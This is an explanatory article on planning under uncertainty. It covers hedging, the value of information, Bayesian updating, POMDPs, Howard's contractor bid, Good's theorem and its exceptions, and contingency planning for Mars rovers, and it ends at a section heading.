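# Planning for contingencies under uncertainty: hedging, the value of information, and when an agent should seek guidance

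## Plans, branches, information and deferral: the basic ideas

Planning under uncertainty is the problem of choosing what to do, now and later, without knowing how events will turn out. Decision theorists call the chooser an *agent*, whether it is a person, a firm or a machine. A *contingency* is an event that may or may not happen and that would change which action is best. Rain is a contingency for someone planning a picnic, but usually not for someone planning to spend the day in bed, because it would not change what they should do.

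An agent that faces a contingency has roughly four options. It can commit to one course of action and accept the outcome. It can *hedge*, which means choosing an action that is rarely the best in hindsight but keeps good responses open under several outcomes. It can gather more information before it chooses, or it can let another party choose. The example of one short journey shows how all four work and how to compare them.

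### Two roads to a town

A traveller wants to reach a town across a river. The bridge route takes 20 minutes if the bridge is open and 60 if it is closed, because she then has to turn back and go round. The highway takes 35 minutes either way. A *belief* is a probability for each way the world might be. She gives probability 0.7 to the bridge being open and 0.3 to it being closed.

If she commits to the bridge, her journey takes 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 60 = 32 minutes on average, three minutes less than the highway. So a traveller who has to commit and cares only about the average should take the bridge, even though it will be the slower route on three days in ten.

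The average is a simple case of *expected utility*. To compute it for an action, an agent gives each possible outcome a number for how good it is (its utility), multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results:

EU(action) = Σ probability(outcome) × utility(outcome)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls maximizing this quantity the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, that is, of choosing good means to one's ends.

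The traveller's sum assumes that she minds every minute equally. The philosopher Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed a way to check this, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains. The test is to offer her a certain 35-minute trip or a gamble between 20 minutes and 60, and ask what chance of the 20 would make the two equally attractive. If she minds every minute equally, her answer will be 0.625, since 35 lies 25/40 of the way from 60 down to 20. Someone who hates being late might answer 0.9 and should take the highway. So should anyone with a train to catch in 40 minutes, because the highway is certain to get her there in time, while the bridge route does so only seven times in ten.

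The 0.7 is also uncertain. A lottery's probabilities are given, but the traveller has to estimate hers, and perhaps she can say only that the figure lies between 0.5 and 0.8. The bridge route then averages between 28 and 40 minutes. One rule for such cases, maxmin expected utility, picks the action whose lowest expected utility is highest, which here is the highway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers that rule arguably much too cautious, because it ignores the rest of the range. Unawareness is a harder problem, because the traveller can't assign a probability to a contingency she has never thought of, such as a landslide on the highway. The arithmetic below takes the 0.7 and the two roads as given, so any errors in them carry over into the results.

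### What it is worth to know

Suppose an always reliable friend could tell the traveller about the bridge before she left. She would drive for 20 minutes on seven days in ten and take the 35-minute highway route on the other three, for an average of 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 35 = 24.5 minutes. The friend's call saves her 7.5 minutes on average. This saving is the call's *value of information*: the expected utility of deciding after learning something, minus the expected utility of deciding without it, not counting any time, money or effort spent on learning it. Because the friend is never wrong, 7.5 minutes is the value of *perfect information*. *Imperfect information*, such as a report about the bridge that is sometimes wrong, cannot be worth more.

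All of that saving comes from the three days in ten when the news changes her route and saves her 25 minutes. The value of the information therefore depends on what she believed beforehand. If she were 95% sure that the bridge was open, the same call would save her only 1.25 minutes on average. It would save her the most, about 9.4 minutes, if she were 62.5% sure, because the two routes would then take equally long on average. The value also depends on what she wants. If she cares only about catching the train in 40 minutes, the call is worth nothing, because she will take the highway whatever her friend says.

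Suppose there is no friend, but a three-minute detour takes the traveller up a hill from which she can see the bridge and still take either route. Her average becomes 24.5 + 3 = 27.5 minutes. She now has a *contingency plan*, which Pollock, in *Some Logical Conundrums for Decision-Theoretic Contingency Planning*, describes as a plan that prescribes different actions depending on what the agent knows when the time comes. The hilltop is the *branch point*, and "bridge if open" and "highway if closed" are the two *branches*. A plan without branches is a sequence of actions. A *policy* prescribes an action for every situation the agent might face, including ones that a sensible plan would never lead to.

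A hedge looks much the same on the map. Suppose a middle road joins both routes further on and takes four minutes longer than either. If the local radio station always reports on the bridge before the middle road forks, the traveller averages 28.5 minutes. In hindsight the middle road is never the best choice, because it takes her 24 minutes when she could have taken 20, or 39 when she could have taken 35. But it spares her the 60-minute trip. The hill is also a hedge by that test, except that she goes there to get the news instead of waiting for news that was coming anyway. If the radio breaks down, the middle road averages at least 36 minutes, which is worse than either plain route. Keeping options open helps only if she will learn something in time to choose between them.

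| What the traveller does | Bridge open | Bridge closed | Average (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits to the bridge | 20 | 60 | 32 |
| Commits to the highway | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Looks from the hill, then chooses | 23 | 38 | 27.5 |
| Takes the middle road with the radio on | 24 | 39 | 28.5 |
| Knows before leaving | 20 | 35 | 24.5 |

Information helps an agent only if it can act on what it learns, and branches help only if it will learn which one to take. Draper, Hanks and Weld, in *Probabilistic Planning with Information Gathering and Contingent Execution*, built a planning program around that observation. Their example is a factory robot that must paint a part, ship it if it is sound or reject it if it is flawed, and then notify a supervisor. Three parts in ten are flawed, and at the start every flawed part has a visible blemish. A robot that cannot inspect can only assume that the part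 is sound, and succeeds with probability 0.7. An inspection misses one blemish in ten and never raises a false alarm, so a robot that inspects before painting and then ships or rejects accordingly fails on only 0.3 × 0.1 of the parts, and succeeds with probability 0.97. If the painting itself fails one time in twenty, that probability drops to 0.92. The robot has to inspect before it paints because paint hides the blemish. The shipping and rejecting branches rejoin at the end, since the robot notifies its supervisor either way.

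### Asking a passer-by

The traveller meets a passer-by and asks whether the bridge is open. This is a *query*, a request to another party for a fact or an instruction, and it has a *query cost* in time, attention and delay. Suppose the passer-by is right 80% of the time, whether the bridge is open or closed.

What should she believe after his answer? Picture a hundred such mornings. The bridge is open on 70 of them, and he says "open" on 56 and "closed" on 14. It is closed on the other 30, and he says "closed" on 24 and "open" on 6. So she hears "open" 62 times, and it is true 56 times: her belief that the bridge is open should rise from 0.7 to 56/62, about 0.90. She hears "closed" 38 times, and on 14 of those mornings the bridge is open all the same, so her belief should fall to 14/38, about 0.37. This is *Bayesian updating*. In symbols, with the answer "open":

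P(open | "open") = (0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 0.90

If the passer-by says "open", the bridge route averages 23.9 minutes and she takes it. If the passer-by says "closed", the bridge route averages 45.3 minutes and she takes the highway. Her journey averages 28.1 minutes over both answers, so the passer-by's information is worth 3.9 minutes. She should stop to ask if talking takes two minutes, but not if it takes five.

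If the passer-by is instead right 55% of the time, his "open" raises her belief that the bridge is open to 0.74, and his "closed" lowers it to 0.66. Both are above 0.625, where the routes tie, so she takes the bridge whatever he says. His answer shifts her belief in the right direction, but it is worth nothing to her because it would not change what she does. For this journey, his answer starts to have value at an accuracy of about 58%, and each percentage point above that is worth 0.18 minutes.

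The value of a query also depends on what else the agent could do. With the hill in reach, the traveller can average 27.5 minutes without asking anyone. If she asks the 80% passer-by, her best plan is to trust him when he says "open" and check from the hill when he says "closed", which brings the average down to 27.1 minutes. Asking him now saves about 0.4 minutes, compared with 3.9 when the hill wasn't an option.

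### Facts, instructions and handing over the wheel

When the traveller asks "Is the bridge open?", she is asking for a fact. She combines the answer with what she already believed and what she wants, and she still makes the choice. Because she can ignore the answer, a free fact never leaves her worse off on average.

When the traveller asks "Which way should I go?", she is asking for an instruction, and the passer-by's answer depends on both what he believes about the bridge and what he supposes she wants. If he thinks she has a train to catch, he may send her to the highway even though he believes the bridge is very probably open. If he says only "take the highway", she cannot tell whether he has bad news about the bridge or has misjudged what she wants. Asking for an instruction saves her the arithmetic, though, and that may be worthwhile if he has understood her well.

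In *deferral*, she goes further and lets the other party make the decision. Suppose she gets into the car of the man who is right 55% of the time, and he takes the bridge when he thinks it is open and the highway when he thinks it is closed. Her average is now 32.6 minutes. It was 32 when she decided on her own, and hearing his opinion did not improve it. Letting him drive makes it slightly worse because she can no longer overrule him.

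A taxi driver's aims matter as much as his knowledge. If he always knows the state of the bridge and wants to get her there quickly, the trip takes 24.5 minutes on average, as good as she could do with perfect information. An unscrupulous driver with the same knowledge who is paid by the minute takes the highway when the bridge is open and the bridge route when it is closed, for an average of 42.5 minutes. If she had only asked him for directions instead of letting him drive, and had known how he was paid, she could have done the opposite of what he said.

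### When looking and asking are moves like any other

When driving, looking and asking can follow one another in any order, the agent needs a model that covers all three. The standard one is the *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), which Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) set out in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, using the example of a robot finding its way around an office building. A POMDP consists of the states the world may be in, the actions open to the agent, the probability that an action in one state leads to another, a reward for each action in each state, and the probability of each observation after each action. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, not on how the agent got there.) Because the agent never sees the state directly, it keeps a belief, which is a probability for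 every state, and updates it after each action and observation by the same Bayesian rule as the traveller. A policy assigns an action to every belief. Sensing is modelled as part of ordinary action. Asking for directions takes time and tends to produce a useful observation, and driving on may produce one too.

In principle this settles when to look and when to ask, because the agent does whatever gives the highest expected reward over the whole course of events. In practice, an agent can rarely compute the answer exactly. With three actions and two possible observations, there are 27 different contingency plans of two steps, 2,187 of three steps and over 14 million of four. Most of these are never the best at any belief, and a good algorithm avoids building many of them, but Kaelbling and colleagues still found their exact method impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations. With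 approximation, they found a very good solution to a hallway problem with 89 states. Approximation methods have improved a great deal since the 1990s, but Laouar, Ho and Sunberg (2026), in *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning*, still call finding good policies under limited planning time a major challenge. Their method processes observations only where they are worth the effort, since information is worth much more at some beliefs than at others, as the bridge example showed.

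Faster computers will not remove the difficulty. In *Complexity of Canadian Traveler Problem Variants*, Fried, Shimony and colleagues (2012) studied a general form of the bridge example, in which each road on a map has a known probability of being blocked and the traveller learns whether it is blocked only when she reaches one end of it. They proved that finding even the best first move is PSPACE-hard, so no known algorithm stays manageable as the map grows. The problem is easy on maps whose routes share no junctions along the way. But if the traveller can also pay to check a distant road, planning becomes hard (NP-hard) even on those maps, although checking can help her on the journey.

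Some of this difficulty may come from writing the problem as a POMDP rather than from the problem itself, as a puzzle of Pollock's illustrates. Three hundred blocks lie on a table, each with its own button. Pressing a button costs two dollars and makes a robot arm try to remove the block, which earns a hundred dollars if it succeeds. Half the blocks are greasy, but nobody knows which, and the arm lifts a greasy block only one time in ten. There are 300 turns, and between turns the player may pay a dollar to look at the table. Everyone Pollock tried it on saw at once that the best plan is to press each button once and never look. A block that is still there after a press must be greasy, so an untouched button is always the better bet, and there are enough untouched buttons to last all 300 turns. Looking could not change any choice, so it is worth nothing. Written as a POMDP, though, the puzzle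 has more than 10^744 reachable beliefs, too many for any machine to list. Pollock grants that a cleverer encoding might still make it manageable. The people he asked solved it by thinking about a single block and noticing that nothing they could learn would matter. Planners that have to work in real time also limit what they consider, preparing a few branches and leaving the rest until they come up.

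## A contractor's bid: what a fact is worth before a decision

The traveller had two roads to choose from and one fact to find out. A firm bidding for a contract can name any price, and its best price depends on two facts: what the job will cost and what the competition will charge. Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, used this problem in "Information Value Theory" (1966) to calculate the value of knowing each fact separately and then both together. Howard and Matheson reprinted it in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984).

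### Four versions of one auction

The firm submits a single sealed price, and the lowest price wins the job. The firm's cost, c, is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid, l, is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 2. The two are independent, so learning one would not change the firm's beliefs about the other.

If the firm bids b, it wins whenever l is above b, which has probability (2 − b)/2. A win earns it b − c, and since c averages 1/2, a win earns b − 1/2 on average. So

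expected profit = (b − 1/2) × (2 − b)/2

A higher bid earns more from each win but wins less often. Expected profit is the product of the average profit per win and the chance of winning. It is zero at b = 1/2 and at b = 2, and because it is a quadratic, it peaks halfway between them, at b = 5/4. At that bid the firm wins three auctions in eight and earns an average of 3/4 per win, so its expected profit is 9/32, or 27/96 in the ninety-sixths that make Howard's comparisons easier to follow. If one unit is a million dollars, that is $281,250.

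Suppose the firm could learn its cost before bidding. Its expected profit would then be (b − c)(2 − b)/2. The best bid is halfway between c and 2, at b = 1 + c/2, and gives an expected profit of (2 − c)²/8. Averaged over all values of c, this is 7/24, or 28/96. Knowing the cost is therefore worth 1/96, or about $10,400.

Suppose instead that the firm could learn the lowest rival bid, l, before bidding. It would bid just under l whenever l was above 1/2, its average cost, and would otherwise stay out. There is a 3/4 chance that l is above 1/2, and when it is, it exceeds 1/2 by 3/4 on average, so the expected profit is 9/16, or 54/96. Learning l is therefore worth 27/96, which equals the firm's expected profit without that information.

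If the firm knew both facts, it would bid just under l whenever l was above c. For a given cost it would earn (2 − c)²/4 on average, twice what it earned when it knew only the cost. Averaged over all possible costs, its profit would be 56/96, so knowing both facts is worth 29/96 more than knowing neither.

| What the firm knows | How it bids | Expected profit | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
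| Neither fact | 5/4 | 27/96 | – |
| Its own cost, c | 1 + c/2 | 28/96 | 1/96 |
| The lowest rival bid, l | Just under l, if l is above 1/2 | 54/96 | 27/96 |
| Both | Just under l, if l is above c | 56/96 | 29/96 |

Learning the cost is worth so little because it moves the firm's bid only within the range from 1 to 3/2, and expected profit hardly changes near the best bid. A bid that misses the best one by d lowers expected profit by d²/2. Not knowing the rival's bid, l, costs the firm much more, in two ways. When the firm bids 5/4 and wins, it could have charged more, up to l. When l is between 1/2 and 5/4, the firm loses a job that it could have taken at a profit. Each of these mistakes costs the firm 13.5/96 on average.

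### Why the two facts are worth more together

Added up separately, the two facts are worth 28/96, but together they are worth 29/96. Once the firm knows the rival's bid, it no longer has to find a price. All it has to decide is whether to take the job at just under l, and the cost settles that. At l = 3/4, a firm that doesn't know its cost takes the job and loses money one time in four. At l = 1/4, it turns down a job that would have paid one time in four. Learning the cost would prevent both mistakes, so it now adds 2/96, twice what it added alone. (All of the gain comes from auctions in which l is below 1, because above 1 the firm wants the job whatever it costs.)

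Economists call facts like these complements. Facts can also be substitutes. If two reliable spies report the same rival bid, the second report is worth nothing. In both cases, an agent that values each question separately can choose badly. If an accountant offers to work out the firm's cost for a fee of 1.5/96, the firm should accept if it has a spy and refuse if it doesn't.

Howard's wider point was that probabilities alone don't determine what information is worth. Claude Shannon's theory of communication measures information only by probabilities, so a report that rules out half of the equally likely possibilities carries one bit, whatever the possibilities are. Howard observed that if losing all your money on the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally probable, news of either carries the same amount of information in Shannon's sense, though nobody would pay the same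 for both.

In the auction, two reports can carry the same amount of information but differ in value. An informant who says only whether l is above or below 1 supplies one bit, worth 3/96, a ninth of the value of knowing l exactly. An accountant who says only whether c is above or below 1/2 also supplies one bit, but it is worth 0.75/96. The value of learning a single fact also depends on the decision. Suppose the client instead offered the firm the job at a set price, take it or leave it. At a price of 1.2, knowing the cost would be worth nothing, since the firm would accept anyway. At a price of 1/2, it would be worth 12/96, even though the firm is equally unsure of its cost in both cases.

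Howard's figures depend heavily on the two facts being independent. Contractors in one town buy the same cement, so a low rival bid may mean the job is cheap. In that case the firm would also learn something about its own cost from the spy's report, and would have to revise its beliefs about both. Winning would be informative too. Capen, Clapp and Campbell analysed this effect for auctions of oil leases in a paper that Howard and Matheson included in the same collection. A tract of seabed holds the same oil whoever buys it, so the winner tends to be the company that most overestimated the oil. In the paper's simplest model, companies' estimates range evenly from zero to twice the true value, and every company bids its full estimate. Against five opponents, the winner pays on average 71% more than the tract is worth. They advise companies to bid well below their own estimates, and usually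 lower still as the number of bidders grows.

### Why free evidence cannot hurt

In all four versions of the auction, knowing more never lowered the firm's expected profit. This follows from a theorem I. J. Good proved in 1967, which states that an agent who maximizes expected utility cannot expect to do worse by getting evidence at no cost before acting. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, call the theorem a cornerstone of decision theory and note that Frank Ramsey had proved a special case about four decades earlier.

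The proof takes a few lines. Write P(s) for the agent's probability that the world is in state s, and u(a, s) for the utility of taking action a in that state. Let a\* be the best action without evidence. Its expected utility is

V₀ = Σₛ P(s) u(a\*, s)

Now suppose that the agent will first receive a signal e. After each signal it picks whatever is best given P(s | e), its updated probabilities. It could still pick a\*, so the action it does pick must be at least as good by those probabilities:

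maxₐ Σₛ P(s | e) u(a, s) ≥ Σₛ P(s | e) u(a\*, s)

To get the expected utility of deciding with the evidence, V₁, weight the left-hand side by the probability of each signal and add up. The same weighting on the right gives back V₀, because updated probabilities, averaged over the signals that might produce them, equal the original ones. So

V₁ ≥ Σₑ P(e) Σₛ P(s | e) u(a\*, s) = Σₛ P(s) u(a\*, s) = V₀

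The two sides are equal only if a\* stays among the best actions after every signal that might arrive. This was true for the traveller whose passer-by was right 55% of the time, who took the bridge whatever he said. The same inequality also applies in the off-switch game, where a machine that defers to a person in effect obtains what that person knows.

The theorem is about averages, calculated with the agent's own probabilities, so evidence can still do harm in a particular case. If the informant reports that the rival's bid is below 1, the firm's best bid drops to 3/4. The firm may then win the job, find that its cost is 0.9, and lose 0.15, whereas its old bid of 5/4 would not have won. The firm should still want the tip, because it expects to gain more from such tips than it loses.

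Good's theorem compares evidence with no evidence. David Blackwell had already shown, in papers of 1951 and 1953, how to compare two sources of evidence with each other. He proved that if adding noise to one source yields another, then every agent who maximizes expected utility does at least as well with the first source in every decision problem. For example, if the answer of the passer-by who was right 80% of the time is reversed at random five times in twelve, it becomes a noisier source that is right 55% of the time. Blackwell also proved the converse, that if no amount of noise turns the first source into the second, then the second is worth more in some decision. For most pairs, neither source can be turned into the other by adding noise, so they can't be ranked without specifying the decision. The informant who halves the range of the rival's bid is worth more in Howard's auction than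 the accountant who halves the range of the cost, but at a fixed price of 1/2 only the accountant is useful.

Each step of Good's proof relies on a condition. The old action a\* must still be available after the signal, and just as good as before. The agent must choose by expected utility once it has the signal, and the probabilities of the states must not depend on what it does. London and Mohseni add the technical condition that the probabilities must add up properly even over infinitely many possibilities. Critics have used the failure of each condition to argue against the theorem.

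### When others hear the news too

Two neighbours each own a house worth 100 and nothing else. A flood will destroy exactly one of the houses, and each is equally likely to be hit. Each owner's utility is the square root of their wealth, so they are risk-averse, and going from 0 to 50 matters much more to them than going from 50 to 100. If they do nothing, each has an even chance of ending up with a utility of 10 or 0, which averages 5. But they can agree that whoever keeps a house will pay the other half its value. Each then ends up with 50 for certain, which gives a utility of 7.07.

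Suppose that before they can sign, someone announces which house the flood will take. The owner whose house will survive no longer has a reason to share, since the other has nothing to offer in return. One ends with 100 and the other with nothing, so before the announcement each expects a utility of 5. The news is true, unambiguous and costs nothing, yet each owner would have given up as much as 25 of a guaranteed 50 to prevent it. Jack Hirshleifer made this argument in 1971. The announcement would have done no damage if it had come after they signed.

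Defenders of Good's theorem can reply that the owner's knowledge did not hurt her. If she alone had learned which house was doomed, and her neighbour suspected nothing, she would have signed when the doomed house was hers and declined when it was his. Her expected utility would have risen from 7.07 to 8.54, while his would have fallen to 3.54. The announcement hurts her because he hears it too, so the contract she would have signed is no longer on offer. The proof assumed that a\* stays available, and here it does not. This reply saves the theorem, but it gives little help to anyone deciding whether to publish a forecast. Her gain would also disappear if the neighbour merely suspected that she had inside knowledge, because he would take her willingness to sign as a sign that his own house was safe, and refuse.

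The contractor's spy raises the same problem. Howard treated the rival's bid as a fact of nature. But a rival who knows about the spy will expect the firm to undercut any bid above 1/2. If the rival can do the job for less than 1/2, it will bid exactly 1/2, and the firm will earn nothing, whereas without a spy it expected to earn 27/96. *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* extends Howard's theory to opponents of this kind. It explains that when a competitor adjusts to what the firm finds out, the state of the world is no longer independent of the firm's actions. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) proves that, generically, every game can have a negative marginal value of information, unless one restricts in advance how the details of the game may change. Without such a restriction, information can hurt players in almost any game, though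 the proof does not show that it usually does.

### Rules under which an agent would rather not know

Good's agent maximizes expected utility before and after the signal. Peter Wakker showed that agents with other kinds of preferences can be averse to information, and the philosopher Lara Buchak has worked out how this aversion arises under risk-weighted expected utility, a rule she defends. The rule starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it, weighted by a function of the probability of getting at least that much. For a cautious agent, the weight might be the square of the probability, so a 50% chance of an improvement would add only a quarter of that improvement's utility.

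Suppose such an agent must choose between a sure 40 units of utility and a gamble that yields either 100 or nothing. She thinks the gamble has a 95% chance of succeeding, so it is worth 100 × 0.95² = 90.25 to her, and she would take it. Before she decides, someone offers her a free report. There is a 90% chance that the report will show the gamble is certain to succeed, and a 10% chance that it will lower the probability of success to 50%. In the second case, the gamble would be worth 100 × 0.5² = 25 to her, so she would take the sure 40.

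She can foresee this. If she accepts the report, she is certain of at least 40 and has a 90% chance of 60 more, which is worth 40 + 60 × 0.9² = 88.6 under her rule. That is less than 90.25, so she turns the report down. An expected-utility maximizer would keep the gamble even after bad news, because a 50% chance of 100 is worth more to it than a sure 40, so the report would neither help nor harm it.

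Many philosophers count this against Buchak's rule. Buchak accepts the consequence and argues that a person who cares about risk in this way has reason to worry about misleading evidence. In the example, the agent now prefers to keep the gamble whatever the report contains. She refuses the report because she expects to abandon that plan if the news is bad. If she could commit to the plan in advance, seeing the report would not make her worse off.

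The same happens to agents who can give only a range for a probability. Suppose a fair coin has landed out of sight, next to a face-down card marked "heads" or "tails". For all the agent knows, the chance that the card is marked "heads" is anything from 0 to 1. She can have 40 for certain, or a bet that pays 100 if the coin shows heads. She uses the maxmin rule from the traveller's case, and the bet is worth 50 to her, so she takes it.

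Now a witness offers to tell her whether the coin and the card match. If they match, the coin shows heads exactly when the card says heads, and if they differ, exactly when it doesn't. In either case the chance of heads could be anything, so her belief about the coin widens from exactly 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1. Statisticians call this widening *dilation*. The bet's lowest expected value falls to zero, so she takes the 40. She knows before hearing the answer that it will cost her 10.

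*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) defines the value of information so that the loss disappears. The decision maker compares policies before the signal arrives, where a policy specifies what to do after each possible signal. Deciding without information means choosing only among policies that do the same thing whatever the signal. Information adds more policies to choose from, which can't lower the best available score, so its value can't fall below zero, whichever rule assigns the scores. In the coin example, betting on heads whatever the witness says guarantees an expected 50. No other policy guarantees more, so the witness's answer is worth 0 instead of −10.

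So the freedom to ignore a signal does protect these agents, as long as they can still ignore the signal after receiving it. The agent with the coin has to keep to her policy even when her own rule tells her to take the 40. A firm can write such a policy into a contract, but a person acting alone may not manage to keep to it. If agents are instead allowed to reconsider, information can have negative value for them. The central question is whether a rational agent should be bound by her earlier plans, and mathematics can't settle it.

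Perfect information avoids this problem. An agent who knows the state for certain picks the best action for it, whatever probability she started from, so she has no reason to depart from her plan. Iskandar proves that under maxmin the value of perfect information is never negative. For the traveller who knew only that the probability of the bridge being open was between 0.5 and 0.8, that value is 7.5 minutes. Without the friend's call she would take the highway, which takes 35 minutes, and with the call her average time is at most 27.5 minutes.

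Iskandar distinguishes this figure from the spread of ordinary values, which analysts may confuse with it. The spread comes from running the ordinary calculation for each probability in the range. For the traveller, the results run from 5 minutes, at 0.8, to about 9.4 minutes, at 0.625. The highest value lies inside the range, so checking only the two ends would miss it. The maxmin value can fall outside the spread. For example, an agent might bet on either side of a coin whose chance of heads lies between 0.2 and 0.8, with a prize of 1 for a right guess. The ordinary value of knowing the result is between 0.2 and 0.5. For a maxmin agent it is 0.8, because either guess guarantees her an expected prize of only 0.2, while knowing the result guarantees the whole prize. If she can choose her guess by tossing a fair coin of her own, she can guarantee an expected prize of 0.5 without any information,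 so the value of knowing the result drops to 0.5.

### Signals that cannot be ignored, and states that depend on the choice

Somebody else may also prevent an agent from ignoring a signal. Li and Pozzi (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Overvaluation in Sequential Decision Making under Epistemic Constraints*, study the owners of bridges, power systems and other structures who must obey safety regulations. A typical rule requires the owner to make a repair once the probability of failure passes a threshold. The owner must share every inspection result with the regulator.

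Suppose a bridge has a 4% chance of failing. A failure would cost its owner 800, and a repair that removes the danger costs 100. The owner's expected loss is 32, so she prefers to wait. The regulator also counts the harm to everyone else, which brings the cost of a failure to 2,000, and therefore requires a repair when the probability is 5% or higher. A free inspection has a one in four chance of raising the probability to 10%, and otherwise lowers it to 2%. At 10%, the owner would still prefer to wait, because her expected loss would be only 80, but she would have to spend 100 on the repair. The inspection therefore raises her expected cost from 32 to 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 16 = 37, and she would pay up to 5 to avoid it. By the regulator's figures, the inspection lowers the expected cost from 80 to 55.

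The threshold can also make the owner overvalue nearly worthless information. If the probability is 5.1%, she has to repair. A crude test that is equally likely to move it to 4.9% or 5.3% adds almost nothing to what she knows about the bridge, but she would pay about 30 for it because half the time it frees her from a repair she considers unnecessary. Li and Pozzi call the two effects information avoidance and information overvaluation, and show how both can arise when an owner inspects and repairs year after year.

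Such inspections arguably aren't free in Good's sense, because each could lead to an order to spend 100. An owner who could keep the result to herself would never lose by looking. With these numbers, the regulator could pay the owner 5 to inspect, and the public would still come out well ahead.

The remaining condition was that the state of the world does not depend on what the agent does. Philosophers test it with Newcomb's problem. A predictor has put $1,000 in a clear box. It has also put $1 million in a closed box, but only if it predicted that the agent would take the closed box alone. The agent may take just the closed box or both. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, and the agent treats her choice as evidence about what the predictor did. The expected value is then $990,000 for taking only the closed box and $11,000 for taking both, so she leaves the $1,000 behind.

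If she can look into the closed box first, for free, she will take both boxes, since the extra $1,000 is there whatever she sees. The predictor will have foreseen this 99% of the time, so an agent who plans to look expects $11,000. By her own reckoning, looking costs her $979,000. Good's proof fails here because it uses one fixed set of probabilities, whereas hers change with the choice she expects to make. Causal decision theorists, who count only what an act brings about, reply that her choice cannot alter what is already in the box. They would take both boxes with or without looking, so for them looking has no value and does no harm. Whether people think the look is harmful therefore depends on the decision theory they already hold.

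Good also assumed that the agent's options and values were settled. London and Mohseni ask what happens if she can stop and work out what she wants. In their example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange, and at first each sees only a choice between splitting it and fighting over it. On reflection, the arborist realizes he wants the seeds, and the baker realizes she wants the rind for its zest. "Split the orange" covers several different acts, and one of them, giving him the seeds and her the rind, suits both better than an unspecified split.

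London and Mohseni's proof resembles Good's. They assume that the value an agent now puts on a rough option equals the average value she expects to put on it after thinking it through. If she values a split at 5, and thinks that on reflection one way of splitting will be worth 8 and another 2, she can expect to choose the one worth 8. They conclude that refining one's values before acting is worthwhile under broad conditions, including in some conflicts where ordinary information can backfire. The result depends on the averaging assumption, which rules out an agent who expects reflection to leave her liking everything less. It also ignores the time reflection takes, which may be the deciding factor for someone who has to submit a bid by five o'clock.

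### Checking bridges before setting out

All of this concerns what an agent should do, but many experiments have suggested that people don't choose their questions this way. These experiments tend to find that people gather information myopically, judging each piece by its immediate use rather than its value to a longer plan.

Ili Ma, Wei Ji Ma and Todd Gureckis challenged that picture in *Information Sampling for Contingency Planning* (2021), using a game that resembles the traveller's problem on a larger map. Their 109 participants had to find the shortest path to a goal when any of several bridges might be closed. Before committing to a path, they could check whether particular bridges were open. The researchers wanted to know which bridges people would check, and whether they had a fallback route in mind when they did.

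One computational model describes a traveler who decides whether to check a bridge by how much longer the journey would take if the bridge were closed and they had to switch to a contingency plan. Imagine two bridges on the planned route, each with a 30% chance of being closed. Closure of the first would add two minutes, because there is another crossing nearby, while closure of the second would add forty. A person planning for contingencies would check the second because its closure would cause the longer delay. Someone who only wanted to reduce uncertainty would have no reason to prefer either bridge, since the two are equally uncertain, just as one bit about the rival's bid and one bit about the cost are equal in Shannon's terms.

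The model fitted the participants' choices well, and its behaviour resembled an approximately optimal solution, though only in its general pattern. The researchers concluded that contingency planning drives how people sample information. The evidence favours that reading over the myopic one, at least for a small map on which people can see every alternative route. But a good fit doesn't show how the participants made their choices, because someone who simply checked the bridges with no other crossing nearby would often choose the same ones without comparing any routes.

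*Human Planning as Optimal Information Seeking*, by Callaway and colleagues, treats planning as a search for information inside one's own head. To observe that search more directly, the researchers designed a task in which participants had to click the mouse to carry out each step, and recorded the clicks. The clicks broadly matched the best possible search, given that each step takes effort. They also departed from it in systematic ways, which the researchers think may come from mental shortcuts or from limits on thinking that their model left out.

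## A Mars rover's day: choosing which contingencies to prepare for

A Mars rover's operators have to write their fallback plans in advance, because they can typically send it commands only once a day. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the rover Perseverance, describes an example day (JPL, 2025) in which the rover receives its commands in a transmission called the *uplink*, makes science observations, drives, takes more pictures, and sleeps. If the drive goes badly, the operators usually can't do anything about it until the next uplink.

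*Planning Under Continuous Time and Resource Uncertainty* (2002), by Bresina, Dearden and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center, describes a solar-powered rover with a list of possible observations, each with a scientific value. Every observation takes time, energy and data storage, and some need light to fall on a rock from a certain angle. The operators can't predict how long a drive will take, because that depends on how much the wheels slip and sink. A slow drive also uses more energy, and the slope of the ground changes how much sunlight the panels collect.

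Plans that ignore this uncertainty usually fail. Bresina and colleagues cite an estimate, without explaining where it comes from, that the 1997 Pathfinder rover spent between 40% and 75% of its time doing nothing because its plans had failed. A year later, in *Incremental Contingency Planning*, Dearden, Meuleau and colleagues (2003) used the rover's telemetry logs and reported only that it was idle for "a substantial amount" of its life. They also attributed some of the idleness to command sequences so cautious that the rover sat waiting even when nothing had gone wrong. So the 40 to 75% is best read as a rough figure for idleness from both causes.

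### Why the rover can't just make a new plan

Bresina and colleagues wanted rovers to be able to replan when something fails, but they gave three reasons for not relying on replanning alone. A rover's computer has to run on little power and withstand radiation, so it is slow and can't always find a new plan in time. Many actions are risky enough that the operators insist on approving them first, which means checking the whole day's plan before the uplink. Some responses also need preparation before the failure. If a backup system takes ten minutes to warm up, the rover has to start warming it before the main system fails, because even a fast computer would make the new plan too late.

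The operators need to prepare some branches on Earth, but they can't prepare one for every contingency. A typical daily plan has about a hundred actions. Even if each action could turn out in only two ways, there would be 2^100 possible days, or about 10^30, and in reality durations and energy use can take any value within a range. The operators also have to understand the finished plan and simulate it within a few hours. They can prepare branches only for the contingencies that matter most, and have to leave the rest to replanning.

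### Two planners that could build branches

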